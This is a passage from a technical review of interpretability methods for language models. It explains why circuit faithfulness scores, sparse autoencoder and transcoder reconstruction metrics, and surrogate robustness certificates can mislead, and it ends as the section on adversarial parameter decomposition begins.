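| Mean | 2.5 | 2.5 | 175% |

The circuit's logit difference is off by 2 on each prompt, yet the ratio of the means is 2.5/2.5, or 100%, and the mean of the ratios is 175%. A much better circuit, with logit differences of 3.5 and 0.9, would have a ratio of means of only 88%. A researcher who only counted right answers would also give the bad circuit a perfect score, because all the logit differences are positive.

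A common variant subtracts a baseline:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)),

where m is the average logit difference and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. If the model scores 4, the circuit 3 and the empty circuit 1, faithfulness is 2/3, while the simple ratio is 3/4. Neither ratio has to lie between 0 and 1. A circuit can exceed 1 by favouring the right answer more strongly than the model does, which happens easily when the circuit omits heads that lower the right answer's score.

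### How the ablation changes the score

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier circuit studies and found that no two tested their circuits in the same way. They then varied the test for the indirect object circuit. Wang and colleagues had described the circuit as a set of edges between heads at particular tokens, but had tested it by ablating whole heads. When Miller and colleagues instead ablated the edges outside the circuit at the specified tokens, the median score was well over 100%. This is worrying because this test most closely matches what Wang and colleagues had claimed.

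Taking activations from one corrupted prompt instead of using a mean over many lowered the score, as did ablating at every token position. The score rose with the number of prompts used to compute the mean. It also depended on the order of the names. Prompts like "When John and Mary went to the store, John…" scored higher than prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John…".

Even with the procedure held fixed, the scores varied widely between prompts. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few scores were in the tens of thousands of per cent. Scores that large could arise when the model's logit difference, which is the denominator, is very small. For example, if the model's logit difference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 1, the circuit recovers 10,000%. Taking the mean of the ratios instead of the ratio of the means raised the overall score substantially.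 Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit is faithful on average but not on many individual prompts.

They argue that some of these choices have no right answer, because the ablation partly defines the task. Their example is a tiny transformer that uses a known mechanism to compute what share of the tokens so far are "x". One edge carries only the tokens' positions. Setting the edge to zero destroys that information and breaks the model, so the edge belongs to the circuit under zero ablation. Patching the edge from another prompt has no effect, since the positions are the same in every prompt, so the edge isn't part of the circuit under patching.

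This had already misled an evaluation, which reported that three automatic search methods failed to recover the true circuits of two such models. The circuits it treated as true were the ones required under zero ablation, but the methods used patching. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of ablation for both and made all three methods work on edges, each method recovered the circuits perfectly. For GPT-2, they suggest zero ablation if a researcher wants the circuit to include the decision to output a name, and mean ablation if the researcher only wants to explain which name the model picks.

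### Comparing the circuit with random ones

A score of 87% is hard to judge without knowing what other circuits would score. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) turns the three criteria into statistical tests. An ideal circuit should do better than the full model on about half the prompts and worse on the rest. Once the circuit is removed, the performance of the rest of the model should be unrelated to the full model's. Removing any edge of the circuit should also matter more than removing an irrelevant edge, for which the test uses edges from randomly added paths.

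They tested six circuits. Two came from transformers built by compiling a program into the weights, and both passed all three tests. A small circuit for repeating earlier text passed two, and a circuit for completing Python documentation passed one. The indirect object circuit failed all three, as did a GPT-2 circuit that completes date ranges with a later year.

The first test depends on the direction of a circuit's errors and ignores their size. A circuit that is always 0.01 below the model fails it. The circuit in the worked example would pass, because it is above the model on one prompt and below it on the other. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure how often their tests miss a real difference, so a pass is weaker evidence than it seems.

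The indirect object circuit did much better against random circuits, and was more faithful than those with 90% of the model's edges. This is less impressive if a few edges are essential, because even a random circuit of that size will probably lack one of them. Still, the result rules out luck as the reason the circuit scored well. Shi and colleagues also found that they could remove about 20% of its edges, and about half of the date circuit's, without making either circuit less faithful.

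One of their results casts doubt on a popular kind of test, removing a circuit to see how badly the model does without it. For both GPT-2 circuits, patching the circuit alone did more damage than patching the whole model. Patching everything produces the model's normal output on the corrupted prompt, whereas patching one part creates a mixture that the model would never produce by itself. The effect disappeared with zero ablation.

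### Looking for the worst prompts

In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for the prompts on which circuits do worst. They ran the circuit on all one million combinations of 1,000 clean and 1,000 corrupted prompts, replacing activations outside the circuit with those from the corrupted prompt. They measured error by KL divergence, which compares the circuit's probabilities for the whole vocabulary with the model's and is zero if they are identical.

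For the indirect object circuit, the mean divergence was 5.15 and the maximum was 14.64. If the model is certain of a token and the divergence is measured with natural logarithms, 5.15 means the circuit gives that token a probability of about 0.6%, and 14.64 means less than one in two million. By this measure, the circuit did badly on average and far worse in the most extreme case.

Many of the worst prompts involved a romantic object, either a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that some parts of the model outside the circuit are inactive in most contexts but become active in romantic ones. The dataset had only eight possible objects, so other objects could be worse. The date circuit was more robust, with a maximum of 5.31. In its ten worst cases, the circuit's most likely output still matched the model's. The errors arose because only a few completions are possible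 after a year like 1694, while the corrupted year, ending in 01, allows nearly any completion.

This test is harder than the original one in two ways. Wang and colleagues selected their circuit using the difference between the model's scores for two names, while the KL divergence also counts every other word the model could predict. The original clean and corrupted prompts differed only in their names, while the new pairs could also differ in place and object. A circuit for choosing between names doesn't have to reproduce how the place or object affects the model's other predictions, so the results count more strongly against the broader claim that the circuit can stand in for the model on these prompts.

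Sampling can also bound how common bad cases are. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso prove, for example, that with 1,049 independent samples, the error at the sample's 99.5th percentile has a 95% chance of being at least as high as the true 99th percentile. However large the sample, the bound doesn't limit the error in the remaining 1% of cases. A worst-case guarantee requires a proof, which researchers have attempted for small models and circuits.

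### Several circuits for one behaviour

Even when a circuit makes no error on any input, other circuits may do equally well. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to list every candidate circuit. In one network, which had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed the XOR of its two inputs, they found many circuits that reproduced the network's output perfectly. They also found several consistent interpretations of what the neurons in a single circuit compute.

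Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for neurons that implement it. XOR can be computed as "a or b, but not both" or as "a without b, or b without a", which have different intermediate steps. They found more than one algorithm whose steps matched the network's perfectly even under intervention, and more than one place in the network where the same algorithm fitted.

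Networks this small may be unrepresentative. Nobody can list every circuit in GPT-2, so we don't know how many would do as well as the published one. There are at least two with similar faithfulness, since Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler circuit. Méloux and colleagues don't conclude that circuits are useless. Any of several equally accurate explanations may be good enough for predicting or controlling a model, but finding out which steps the model takes requires further criteria to choose between them.

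### Faster patching and a second average

GPT-2 small has about ten thousand edges and an 8-billion-parameter model has about a million, so patching them one by one is slow. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once. It multiplies the change in each activation by the slope of the output:

estimated effect = (a_corrupted − a_clean) · ∂m/∂a,

where a is the activation and m is the logit difference. Edge attribution patching (EAP) applies this to edges, and it takes two forward runs of the model and one backward pass to compute the slopes.

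The estimate is a local linear approximation, so it can be wrong when the slope changes between the clean and corrupted inputs. The tent network from the first section outputs 0.5 at x = 0.5 and 0 at x = 2. If these are the clean and corrupted inputs, the true effect is −0.5. The slope at the clean input is +1, so the estimate over the distance of 1.5 is +1.5, which is too large and has the wrong sign. EAP-IG, which is based on Integrated Gradients, averages the slope at several points between the clean and corrupted inputs. In the tent network, the average slope over the whole interval is −1/3, which gives the correct effect of −0.5. In a real network, EAP-IG is still an approximation, but it is usually more accurate than an estimate from the slope at the clean input alone.

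Both methods give every edge a score for each prompt. Researchers then average each edge's scores over the dataset, and add edges from the top of the ranking until the circuit is faithful enough, usually at least 80%. There are therefore two averages, one to choose the circuit and one to grade it. The first can combine edges that never work together:

| Edge | Score on half the prompts | Score on the other half | Average |
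|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

A two-edge circuit will include A and B, which never both matter on the same prompt, and leave out C, the only edge that matters on every prompt.

### One circuit from two tasks

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, showed that this happens in practice by deliberately mixing two tasks. One was addition, such as "10 + 50 =". The other was entity binding, where the model reads what each box contains, such as a key in box D and a rose in box C, and should then complete "Box D contains the" with "key". They used EAP-IG on Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and kept the top 5% of edges. The scores below use the faithfulness ratio with a baseline.

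| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| An equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Neither single-task circuit works on the other task, so the model seems to use different mechanisms for addition and entity binding. Yet the mixture produced one circuit that did well on both. Its edges suggest that it combines parts of two mechanisms, though its scores alone could be mistaken for evidence of a shared one. Of its edges, 28% appeared in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity binding circuit, and 2% in neither. Rai and colleagues found the same pattern with other pairs of tasks, two other models and two other ways of scoring edges.

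The size of these circuits helps to explain the result. Five per cent of a million edges is about 50,000, which leaves plenty of room for two mechanisms. The mixed circuit also beat the dedicated one on entity binding with the same number of edges, so ranking edges by their average score didn't find the best circuit of that size even for a single task.

### Variants of the same task

Even a dataset for one task could contain several mechanisms. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks: the indirect object task, entity binding, addition, and completing a repeated sequence. The variants differed in complexity, wording or subject matter, such as using three people instead of two, or single letters instead of names. For each variant they found a circuit on 600 prompts, then tested it on 200 prompts from another variant of the same task. They counted a failure if the circuit was less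 faithful on the second variant than that variant's own circuit, by more than sampling noise would explain.

This gave 136 pairs across three models:

| Task | Both circuits transfer | One transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The totals mostly reflect entity binding, which supplies 101 of the 136 pairs. Without it, 15 pairs transfer both ways, 16 one way and 4 neither way, so the share that transfers fully is still below half. The indirect object task has the lowest rate of full transfer, at 3 of 21 pairs. A circuit found on one set of templates therefore may not explain the task in general.

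It is harder to say how many of these pairs involve different mechanisms. The best evidence of a difference comes from the seven pairs in which neither circuit transfers. Transfer in only one direction has at least two explanations. One variant's mechanism might include the other's, or the two might partly overlap. Faithfulness can drop sharply in either case. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, the circuit for questions about the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth object.

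The overlap between two circuits' edges only weakly predicts whether the circuits work on each other's prompts. Rai and colleagues divided the number of edges that two circuits share by the number that appear in either. The median was 0.45 when neither circuit transferred to the other's prompts, 0.55 when one did and 0.54 when both did. For circuits of equal size, 0.45 means they share about 62% of their edges, so circuits that fail on each other's prompts can still have most of their edges in common. The overlap also doesn't distinguish one-way transfer from two-way transfer.

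### A circuit for each prompt

One way to avoid mixing mechanisms is to trace every prompt separately and only then look for patterns. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called ACC++, which needs no corrupted prompts and, unlike the attribution graphs described earlier, no transcoder.

ACC++ explains why a head attends from one token to another. As before, the head's score for the pair is x_q · W · x_k. Any matrix W is a sum of simple parts, each with a strength σ and two directions u and v, so the score is

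Σ σ_i (x_q · u_i)(v_i · x_k).

Each earlier component contributes to x_q along each direction u_i. Franco and colleagues call each such contribution a signal, and they define signals for x_k in the same way, using the directions v_i. They rank signals by their estimated effect on how much the head attends to the token, and remove the strongest ones until this attention falls below a threshold. They make the removed signals edges in the circuit, then repeat the process for the heads that produced those signals, working back to the start of the model.

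On the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, these circuits have 85 components and 154 edges on average, compared with 205 and 639 for the earlier version of the method. Franco and colleagues had a language model describe each signal in words, and 63% of the descriptions fitted the signal's strongest examples significantly better than random text. In Gemma 2 2B, a larger model, only 31% did. This test is quite easy to pass, and Franco and colleagues say it separates signal from noise but doesn't measure how good a description is. The method also tests whether a signal causes attention, which isn't the same as accounting for the model's answer.

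The circuits for single prompts form distinct clusters. In GPT-2, the clusters depend strongly on the order of the names, and heads in different clusters receive different signals about which name to choose. This may partly explain why Miller and colleagues got different faithfulness scores for the two orders. In Pythia-160M, another small model, the clusters depend more on the wording. When Franco and colleagues repeated the task in several languages, the components were largely the same but the signals were often specific to a language, which a circuit that only lists heads would not show.

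### Grouping prompts before averaging

Rai and colleagues propose a compromise between one circuit per task and one per prompt. They sort the prompts into groups, average the edge scores within each group, and find a circuit for each group. In the example with edges A, B and C, this would give one circuit with A and C and another with B and C.

Their version groups prompts by their edge scores. For each prompt, they mark the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total score. They compress these marks to 20 numbers per prompt, then cluster the prompts with a standard algorithm. They don't give the algorithm the task or variant each prompt came from.

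On a GPT-2 dataset that mixed the indirect object task with repeated sequences, the method found seven groups, each with prompts from only one task. Circuits from the repeated-sequence groups were highly faithful on that task but scored near zero on almost all the indirect object prompts, and the reverse was true of circuits from the indirect object groups. When Rai and colleagues split the prompts at random, every circuit worked about equally well on both tasks, as expected of circuits that mix mechanisms.

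Within a task, the results are weaker. For the seven pairs of variants in which neither circuit transfers, clustering put the two variants in different groups, but the resulting circuits clearly specialised in different variants in only four pairs. A fifth pair showed a weaker pattern, and random splits produced a boundary in two of the seven. For the other 129 pairs, clustering wasn't consistently better than random splitting. Rai and colleagues also had to supply the number of groups for these tests because the automatic rule created too many.

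It isn't clear that a group corresponds to a mechanism. A model may process prompts with similar edge scores in the same way, but the scores are approximations, and different clustering choices could give different groups. Two of the four indirect object groups in GPT-2 consisted of prompts with letters in place of names, yet only one of those two groups' circuits was most faithful on such prompts. Rai and colleagues treat the groups as hypotheses to test.

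Grouping also makes the explanation harder to apply. A set of circuits needs a rule for which circuit applies to a new prompt, just as the tent network needs a rule for which of its two pieces applies to a given x. Rai and colleagues leave open how to assign new prompts to groups and what to do with groups that nobody can describe in words.

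## Sparse autoencoders and transcoders, accurate on average over a corpus

Researchers train sparse autoencoders and transcoders on millions or billions of tokens of general text, whereas they usually average a circuit over prompts for a single task. Training optimizes accuracy only on average across the corpus, but researchers then use the learned features to interpret whichever prompt interests them.

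### How the two networks are trained

A sparse autoencoder takes an activation vector x and computes

z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre.

The vector z holds the activation of every feature in the dictionary, x̂ is the reconstruction of x, and the two b's are learned constants. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, give the standard loss for one token as

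‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

where ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the feature activations and λ sets how strongly training favours sparsity.

A per-layer transcoder has the same structure, but x is the input to an MLP and the target is the MLP's output, so the loss becomes

‖MLP(x) − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* reports that transcoders for language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters did at least as well as sparse autoencoders on sparsity, faithfulness and readability. *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025) uses the same loss to train transcoders for models of biological cells.

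The penalty on z shrinks strong features and removes weak ones. Suppose an activation contains a single feature of unit length with strength a. Training then minimises (a − z)² + λz, and the best value is z = a − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 1, a feature of strength 3 shrinks to 2.5 and a feature of strength 0.4 is set to zero. Gao and colleagues avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k most active features on each token, a rule called TopK. But TopK gives every token the same number of features, however simple or complicated the token is.

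### Why rare inputs count for little

Training minimises the average of this loss over all tokens in the corpus, and the dictionary has a limited number of entries. Suppose there is room for one more feature:

| Candidate feature | How often it occurs | Error it removes when it occurs | Reduction in average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 token in 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.0001 |
| B | 1 token in 1,000,000 | 10 | 0.00001 |

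Training prefers A, although B matters a hundred times more on the tokens where it occurs.

Real dictionaries show this effect. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) cites earlier work in which features for particular cities, foods and chemical elements entered the dictionary predictably according to how often they occurred. Sharkey and colleagues describe a case that matters more for safety, in which autoencoders trained on ordinary pretraining text generally had no good features for refusing harmful requests, while autoencoders trained on text formatted as chats did. The model could refuse either way, so someone who relied on the first kind of dictionary would have missed this behaviour.

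### A small error on one score can be a large one on another

The simplest score is the normalised reconstruction error, which is the mean squared error divided by the error from always guessing the mean activation. A score of 0 is perfect, and 1 is no better than that guess. The score weights each direction by its variance, regardless of its effect on the output. Suppose an activation has two coordinates with variances of 99 and 1, and the model's answer depends only on the second. A surrogate that reproduces the first coordinate perfectly and always outputs the mean of the second has an error of 0.01, but it loses all the information that determines the answer.

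To measure the effect on the output, researchers run the model with x̂ in place of x and record its loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token. They often report the share of loss recovered,

(L_zero − L_surrogate) / (L_zero − L_model),

where L_zero is the loss when they set the activation to zero. Zeroing the residual stream does so much damage that even a poor surrogate gets a high score.

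In 2024, Gao and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on 40 billion tokens, using activations from a layer five-sixths of the way through GPT-4. The autoencoder recovered 98.2% of the loss. But with it inserted at that layer, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

Both figures describe the same loss. In an invented example, a model's loss is 2, zeroing the layer raises it to 12, and inserting the autoencoder raises it to 2.18. The autoencoder recovers 9.82 of the 10 points of loss added by zeroing the layer, or 98.2%. If ten times as much training compute lowers the loss by about 8%, a model trained with a tenth of the compute would also have a loss of about 2.18. Loss falls slowly as compute grows, so a small increase in loss can be equivalent to a large cut in training compute.

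The GPT-4 figure describes one early dictionary, so it doesn't establish a limit on the method. It is more useful as a warning about percentages given without a baseline. The loss also depends on the text used to train the autoencoders. Sharkey and colleagues cite a study of GPT-2 small in which inserting reconstructions cut performance by 40% when the autoencoders were trained on the model's full range of text, but by 10% when they were trained on text from the task.

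It is less clear whether these errors are unusually harmful for their size. Engels and colleagues describe an earlier finding that replacing an activation with its reconstruction raised the loss more than a random change of the same size did, which suggested that autoencoders systematically lose something the model needs. But in follow-up work the effect disappeared when the comparison used changes in the direction from one real activation to another instead of random directions. Random changes seem to harm models unusually little, which makes reconstruction errors look worse by comparison.

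None of these scores measures the accuracy of the labels that researchers attach to features, so a reconstruction can be accurate while the explanation a person reads is wrong. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An automated method gave the label "stop" a high score because it covers every case in which the feature is active, even though it also covers many in which the feature is inactive. They found that overly broad labels become a bigger problem as dictionaries grow and features become more specific. They also say that many features, especially in GPT-4, still responded to several unrelated things.

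### What larger dictionaries leave behind

If the missing features are merely rare, a larger dictionary should eventually include them. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to the normalised error of their GPT-4 autoencoders with n features in the dictionary and k active on each token:

exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k · ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k).

Only the first term depends on the dictionary size n, and it shrinks as n grows. With 32 active features, the formula gives an error of about 0.42 for a dictionary of 131,072 features and 0.30 for one of 16 million, and the error never falls below 0.20. Allowing 128 active features lowers this floor only to about 0.18. The floor is extrapolated from a fitted curve, and Gao and colleagues say they didn't initially expect to find a floor. They suggest that activations may contain some unstructured noise, or structure of another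 kind.

Engels and colleagues studied the remaining error in published autoencoders for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted a linear map to predict an autoencoder's error from the activation. The map accounted for between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, so the error was not purely random. The size of the error was easier to predict, with a linear probe accounting for 70% to 95% of its variance.

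They then split the error into the part that the linear map predicts and the rest, which they call nonlinear error. As dictionaries in the middle layers grew, with the number of active features held fixed, the linear part shrank and the nonlinear part stayed roughly constant. For example, if a small dictionary leaves 30% of the variance unexplained and the linear map predicts half of that, the nonlinear part is 15% of the variance. It is still 15% if a larger dictionary leaves 20% unexplained and the map predicts a quarter of that.

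The linear part of the error seems to contain features the dictionary hasn't learned yet, while the nonlinear part seems to be mostly something else. When Engels and colleagues trained new autoencoders on the nonlinear error, it was harder to reconstruct than the linear error and yielded less interpretable features. The model still uses the nonlinear error, since each part of the error raised the model's loss roughly in proportion to its size. Choosing the active features more carefully for each token barely reduced the nonlinear error, while using information from autoencoders at earlier components helped more.

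Larger dictionaries also did poorly on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones. Someone with a small dictionary can therefore tell roughly which parts of a text a larger one will reconstruct badly. Increasing dictionary size improves average accuracy, but accuracy remains uneven across contexts.

Zero reconstruction error would not guarantee an explanation either. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary could reconstruct every activation perfectly with a single active feature, by giving each activation its own entry. Such an entry would provide no information about any other input.

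### When the text changes

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested whether a simplified model that matches the original on familiar data also matches it on other data. They simplified attention heads by reducing the number of dimensions a head uses, clustering its representations, or making it attend to only one token. They didn't use sparse autoencoders, but the problem they looked for could affect any surrogate that researchers fit to or check against a limited dataset.

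Researchers trained small transformers to close brackets in the right order. After "([]", for example, the next closing bracket must be ")". There were 20 kinds of bracket, nested up to ten deep. On patterns of opening and closing brackets that had appeared in training, a simplified version with only four dimensions in its second attention layer made almost exactly the same predictions as the original model. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. A researcher who studied the simplified model would have concluded that the original had learned something less general than it had.

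The opposite also happened when brackets were nested more deeply than in training. The original model was right about 75% of the time, and the version that attended to one token did slightly better. That simplification doesn't depend on any data, and it was faithful on every other test set, so fitting a surrogate to more varied text might reduce such failures but not remove them all.

Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in models that predict the next character of computer code. They trained the models on Java, and the simplified versions matched the originals less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The gap was largest where the model had to do something precise, such as repeat a name from earlier in the code. Simplifying one head, which appears to do this copying, left 75% of the correct predictions for repeated names unchanged in Java and as few as 61% in other languages. The gaps were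 smaller for whitespace and keywords, which are often easy to guess from local context. More deeply nested Java code produced no clear gap, so unfamiliar data doesn't always expose a bad simplification.

One explanation is that the information a model needs for unfamiliar inputs may account for little of the variance on familiar ones, so the simplification discards it. Sparse dictionaries are also trained to reduce average error, so they could plausibly discard such information too. But the models were small, and Friedman and colleagues simplified only one component at a time.

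The closest test of sparse autoencoders themselves is *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* by Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), who trained probes (classifiers that read a model's activations) on 113 datasets. Some probes used the raw activations and others used a small set of autoencoder features. If the features correspond to real concepts, the probes that use them should rely less on accidental patterns in the training data and stay more accurate when the text changes.

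Eight of the datasets had test examples that differed from the training examples. Kantamneni and colleagues translated some of the text, replaced historical figures with cartoon characters, or used harder versions of a grammar task and a logic task. On Gemma 2 9B, probes on autoencoder features generally did worse than logistic regression on the raw activations. The features also gave no consistent advantage when training data were scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled.

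Part of the problem was that some of the chosen features were irrelevant. A probe for the phrase "living room" used eight features, including one labelled as mentions of living rooms and another as objects and materials in scientific experiments. Kantamneni and colleagues had a language model rank the features by relevance and kept only the top one. This raised the probe's chance of ranking a positive example above a negative one by 0.024 on the shifted text. On a logic task the gain was 0.052. These modest gains are consistent with their other hypothesis, that relevant features can themselves stop working when the text changes.

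A probe's accuracy measures how useful the features are for finding a chosen concept, not how faithfully they describe the model, which may not use the concept in the form the researcher has in mind. Sharkey and colleagues also mention a success from this line of research, a single feature that classified sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical more accurately than a dataset's official labels. But the tests on shifted data undermine the idea that an interpretable feature will automatically generalise well.

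*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) argues that surrogates make behaviour on new distributions hard to predict because their mathematical form differs from the network's. The paper proposes decomposing the network's own weights instead.

### Different features after a rewording

Even a small change of distribution can change the explanation. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) measured how much a surrogate's most active features can change when someone rewords a sentence without changing its meaning. They studied autoencoders for GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.2 1B and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek's R1, and transcoders for all of these except the Qwen model.

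They took sentences from Wikipedia, picked a word with several meanings in each, and recorded the activations at that word. They then reworded the text at three levels. The smallest change replaced one other word with a synonym, the next replaced every content word before the chosen one, and the largest was a full paraphrase by a language model.

To compare features, they took the 20 most active before and after, and divided the number in both lists by the number in either. Identical lists score 1. If the lists share s features, the score is s/(40 − s), so sharing ten gives a score of 1/3. These were the scores in the worst layer of each model:

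| Model | Surrogate | One synonym | Full paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Autoencoder | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| GPT-2 | Transcoder | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Autoencoder | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Transcoder | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Autoencoder | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Transcoder | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Autoencoder | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Transcoder | 0.56 | 0.21 |
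| Qwen 1.5B | Autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.12 |

For GPT-2's autoencoder, 0.27 means that eight or nine of the 20 features remained, and 0.05 means that about two did. This autoencoder is the least stable surrogate in the table, while GPT-2's transcoder is the most stable. Neither kind is consistently better across the models.

To compute the scores, Ladner and Althoff drew a box around the activations of each sentence's rewordings and searched inside it for the point with the lowest overlap. The box contains many combinations of activations that no rewording produces. If two rewordings have activations (0, 1) and (1, 0), for example, the box around them also contains (0, 0) and (1, 1). The overlap between two actual sentences could therefore be higher than the table suggests. The search may also have missed a point with even lower overlap, so each score is an upper limit on the lowest overlap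 in the box.

The paper's opening illustration has the same limitation. It shows features related to biology disappearing when a request is slightly reworded, so an auditor who relied on them would let the request through. But the features listed for the reworded request come from a point found by searching the box, and the reworded sentence itself may not produce them.

Low overlap also doesn't prove that a surrogate is wrong. If the model processes the reworded sentence differently, the features should change too. Ladner and Althoff report that the model changed its next-token prediction on 21% of the smallest rewordings. The overlap scores alone can't distinguish an unstable model from an unstable explanation.

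### A guarantee for one neighbourhood

Ladner and Althoff therefore also measured the surrogate's error directly, and looked for a limit on it that holds everywhere in the box. They call a surrogate δ-equivalent to the model on a set of activations H if, for every h in H,

max_j |target_j(h) − surrogate_j(h)| ≤ δ,

where j runs over the coordinates. For an autoencoder the target is h itself, and for a transcoder it is the MLP's output. This is a worst-case guarantee, although only for the box around one sentence's rewordings, at one word and one layer.

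The smallest valid δ depends heavily on the size of the neighbourhood. For the tent network from the first section and the surrogate y = x, it is 0 for x from 0.8 to 1. For x from 0.4 to 1.4, it is 0.8, because at x = 1.4 the network outputs 0.6 and the surrogate outputs 1.4.

To certify a bound, a verifier passes the whole box through the model's component and the surrogate at once. Linear steps are easy to calculate. At each nonlinear step, the verifier approximates the function with a straight line plus a margin wide enough to contain every possible value. These margins make the final bound larger than necessary but never too small. Searching for points with large errors gives a lower limit, so the worst error lies between that limit and the certified bound.

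For GPT-2's autoencoder at layer 1, the certified error was typically below 1 in every coordinate. Ladner and Althoff note that rewording a sentence can change the model's activations by about as much. The certified error grew in later layers, to a degree that they think arguably rules out meaningful interpretation. The errors found by the search grew too, so the increase is not only due to the verifier becoming less precise. The other models showed the same trend with depth, although the gap between the certified error and the error found by the search was wider for surrogates that use TopK or JumpReLU, which are harder to bound tightly.

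They then retrained GPT-2's layer-6 autoencoder with a penalty on the range of errors possible within each neighbourhood. This cut the certified bound by about 90%. It also reduced the average number of active features from 74 to 14, so the improvement didn't come from using more features. However, the retrained autoencoder reconstructed the original sentences slightly less accurately.

The benefit disappears in very small neighbourhoods. In a separate test, Ladner and Althoff used boxes of the same size for every sentence and retrained the autoencoder for each size. These are the median certified bounds:

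| Distance allowed in each coordinate | Original autoencoder | Retrained autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11 | 30 |
| 0.05 | 68 | 40 |
| 0.1 | 320 | 95 |

For the smallest boxes, the original autoencoder had the better guarantee, presumably because it is more accurate on the sentence itself. The boxes around actual rewordings were much larger, with a median radius of about 0.7 for the test sentences. In those boxes, even the retrained autoencoder had a median error bound of about 50, so the guarantee allows errors far larger than the differences between rewordings.

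A smaller error didn't make the list of features stable either. The verifier can calculate the lowest and highest values each feature could take before the ReLU anywhere in the box. A feature is certain to stay in the top 20 if fewer than 20 others could reach its lowest value. After retraining, only two or three of the original 20 passed this test.

That count is probably too pessimistic, because it lets every competing feature reach its highest value at once, which may be impossible. The retrained autoencoder also had only 14 active features on an average sentence, so a list of 20 usually includes some that weren't active. Ladner and Althoff attribute the low count to the model itself not being very robust. This is reasonable, given that 21% of predictions changed, but the test doesn't establish how many of the lost features reflect real changes in the model.

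The certificates also don't yet combine into one for the whole network. Combining the certificates for two layers requires every activation the first layer could output to fall inside the box certified for the second. At layer 6 of GPT-2, the certified boxes were about five times too small for this.

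## Adversarial parameter decomposition, local explanations meant to add up

Two explanations can each be exact on one input and still fail when combined. Suppose a researcher lists the weights that matter on one prompt, then does the same for a second prompt. A model that keeps only the weights on either list should reproduce the original model on both prompts, but it won't if a weight from the second list disturbs the computation on the first prompt. Bushnaq and colleagues designed adversarial parameter decomposition to prevent this. It splits a network's weights into simple parts and tries to ensure that explanations of single inputs, stated in terms of those parts, can be merged into an explanation of the whole network.

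### Two parts that cancel

Suppose that on prompt 1, part A adds 5 to the output and part B subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, so a test that removes every supposedly unimportant part at once would label both unimportant. But removing either one alone changes the output by 5.

Now suppose prompt 2 needs A but not B. The combined explanation then includes A but not B, so its output on prompt 1 is 5 too high, even though each prompt's own explanation was exact on that prompt.

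Bushnaq and colleagues use a stricter test. On each input, every set of parts that includes all the important ones must reproduce the output. A and B then both count as important on prompt 1, which makes the explanation longer but safe to combine with explanations of other prompts. If S₁ contains the important parts for prompt 1 and S₂ contains those for prompt 2, their union contains both sets of important parts, so it reproduces the output on both prompts. The same holds for any number of inputs.

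They also give an extreme example of what the weaker test allows. One could invent a component for each training input that produces the model's output on that input when every other component is removed, then add a leftover component so that they all sum to the model's weights. Each input would then have an exact explanation with a single component, but the components would only be a lookup table, which anyone could build without looking inside the model. The stricter test rules this out because keeping the components for two inputs at once would generally spoil the output on both.

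### Splitting the weights

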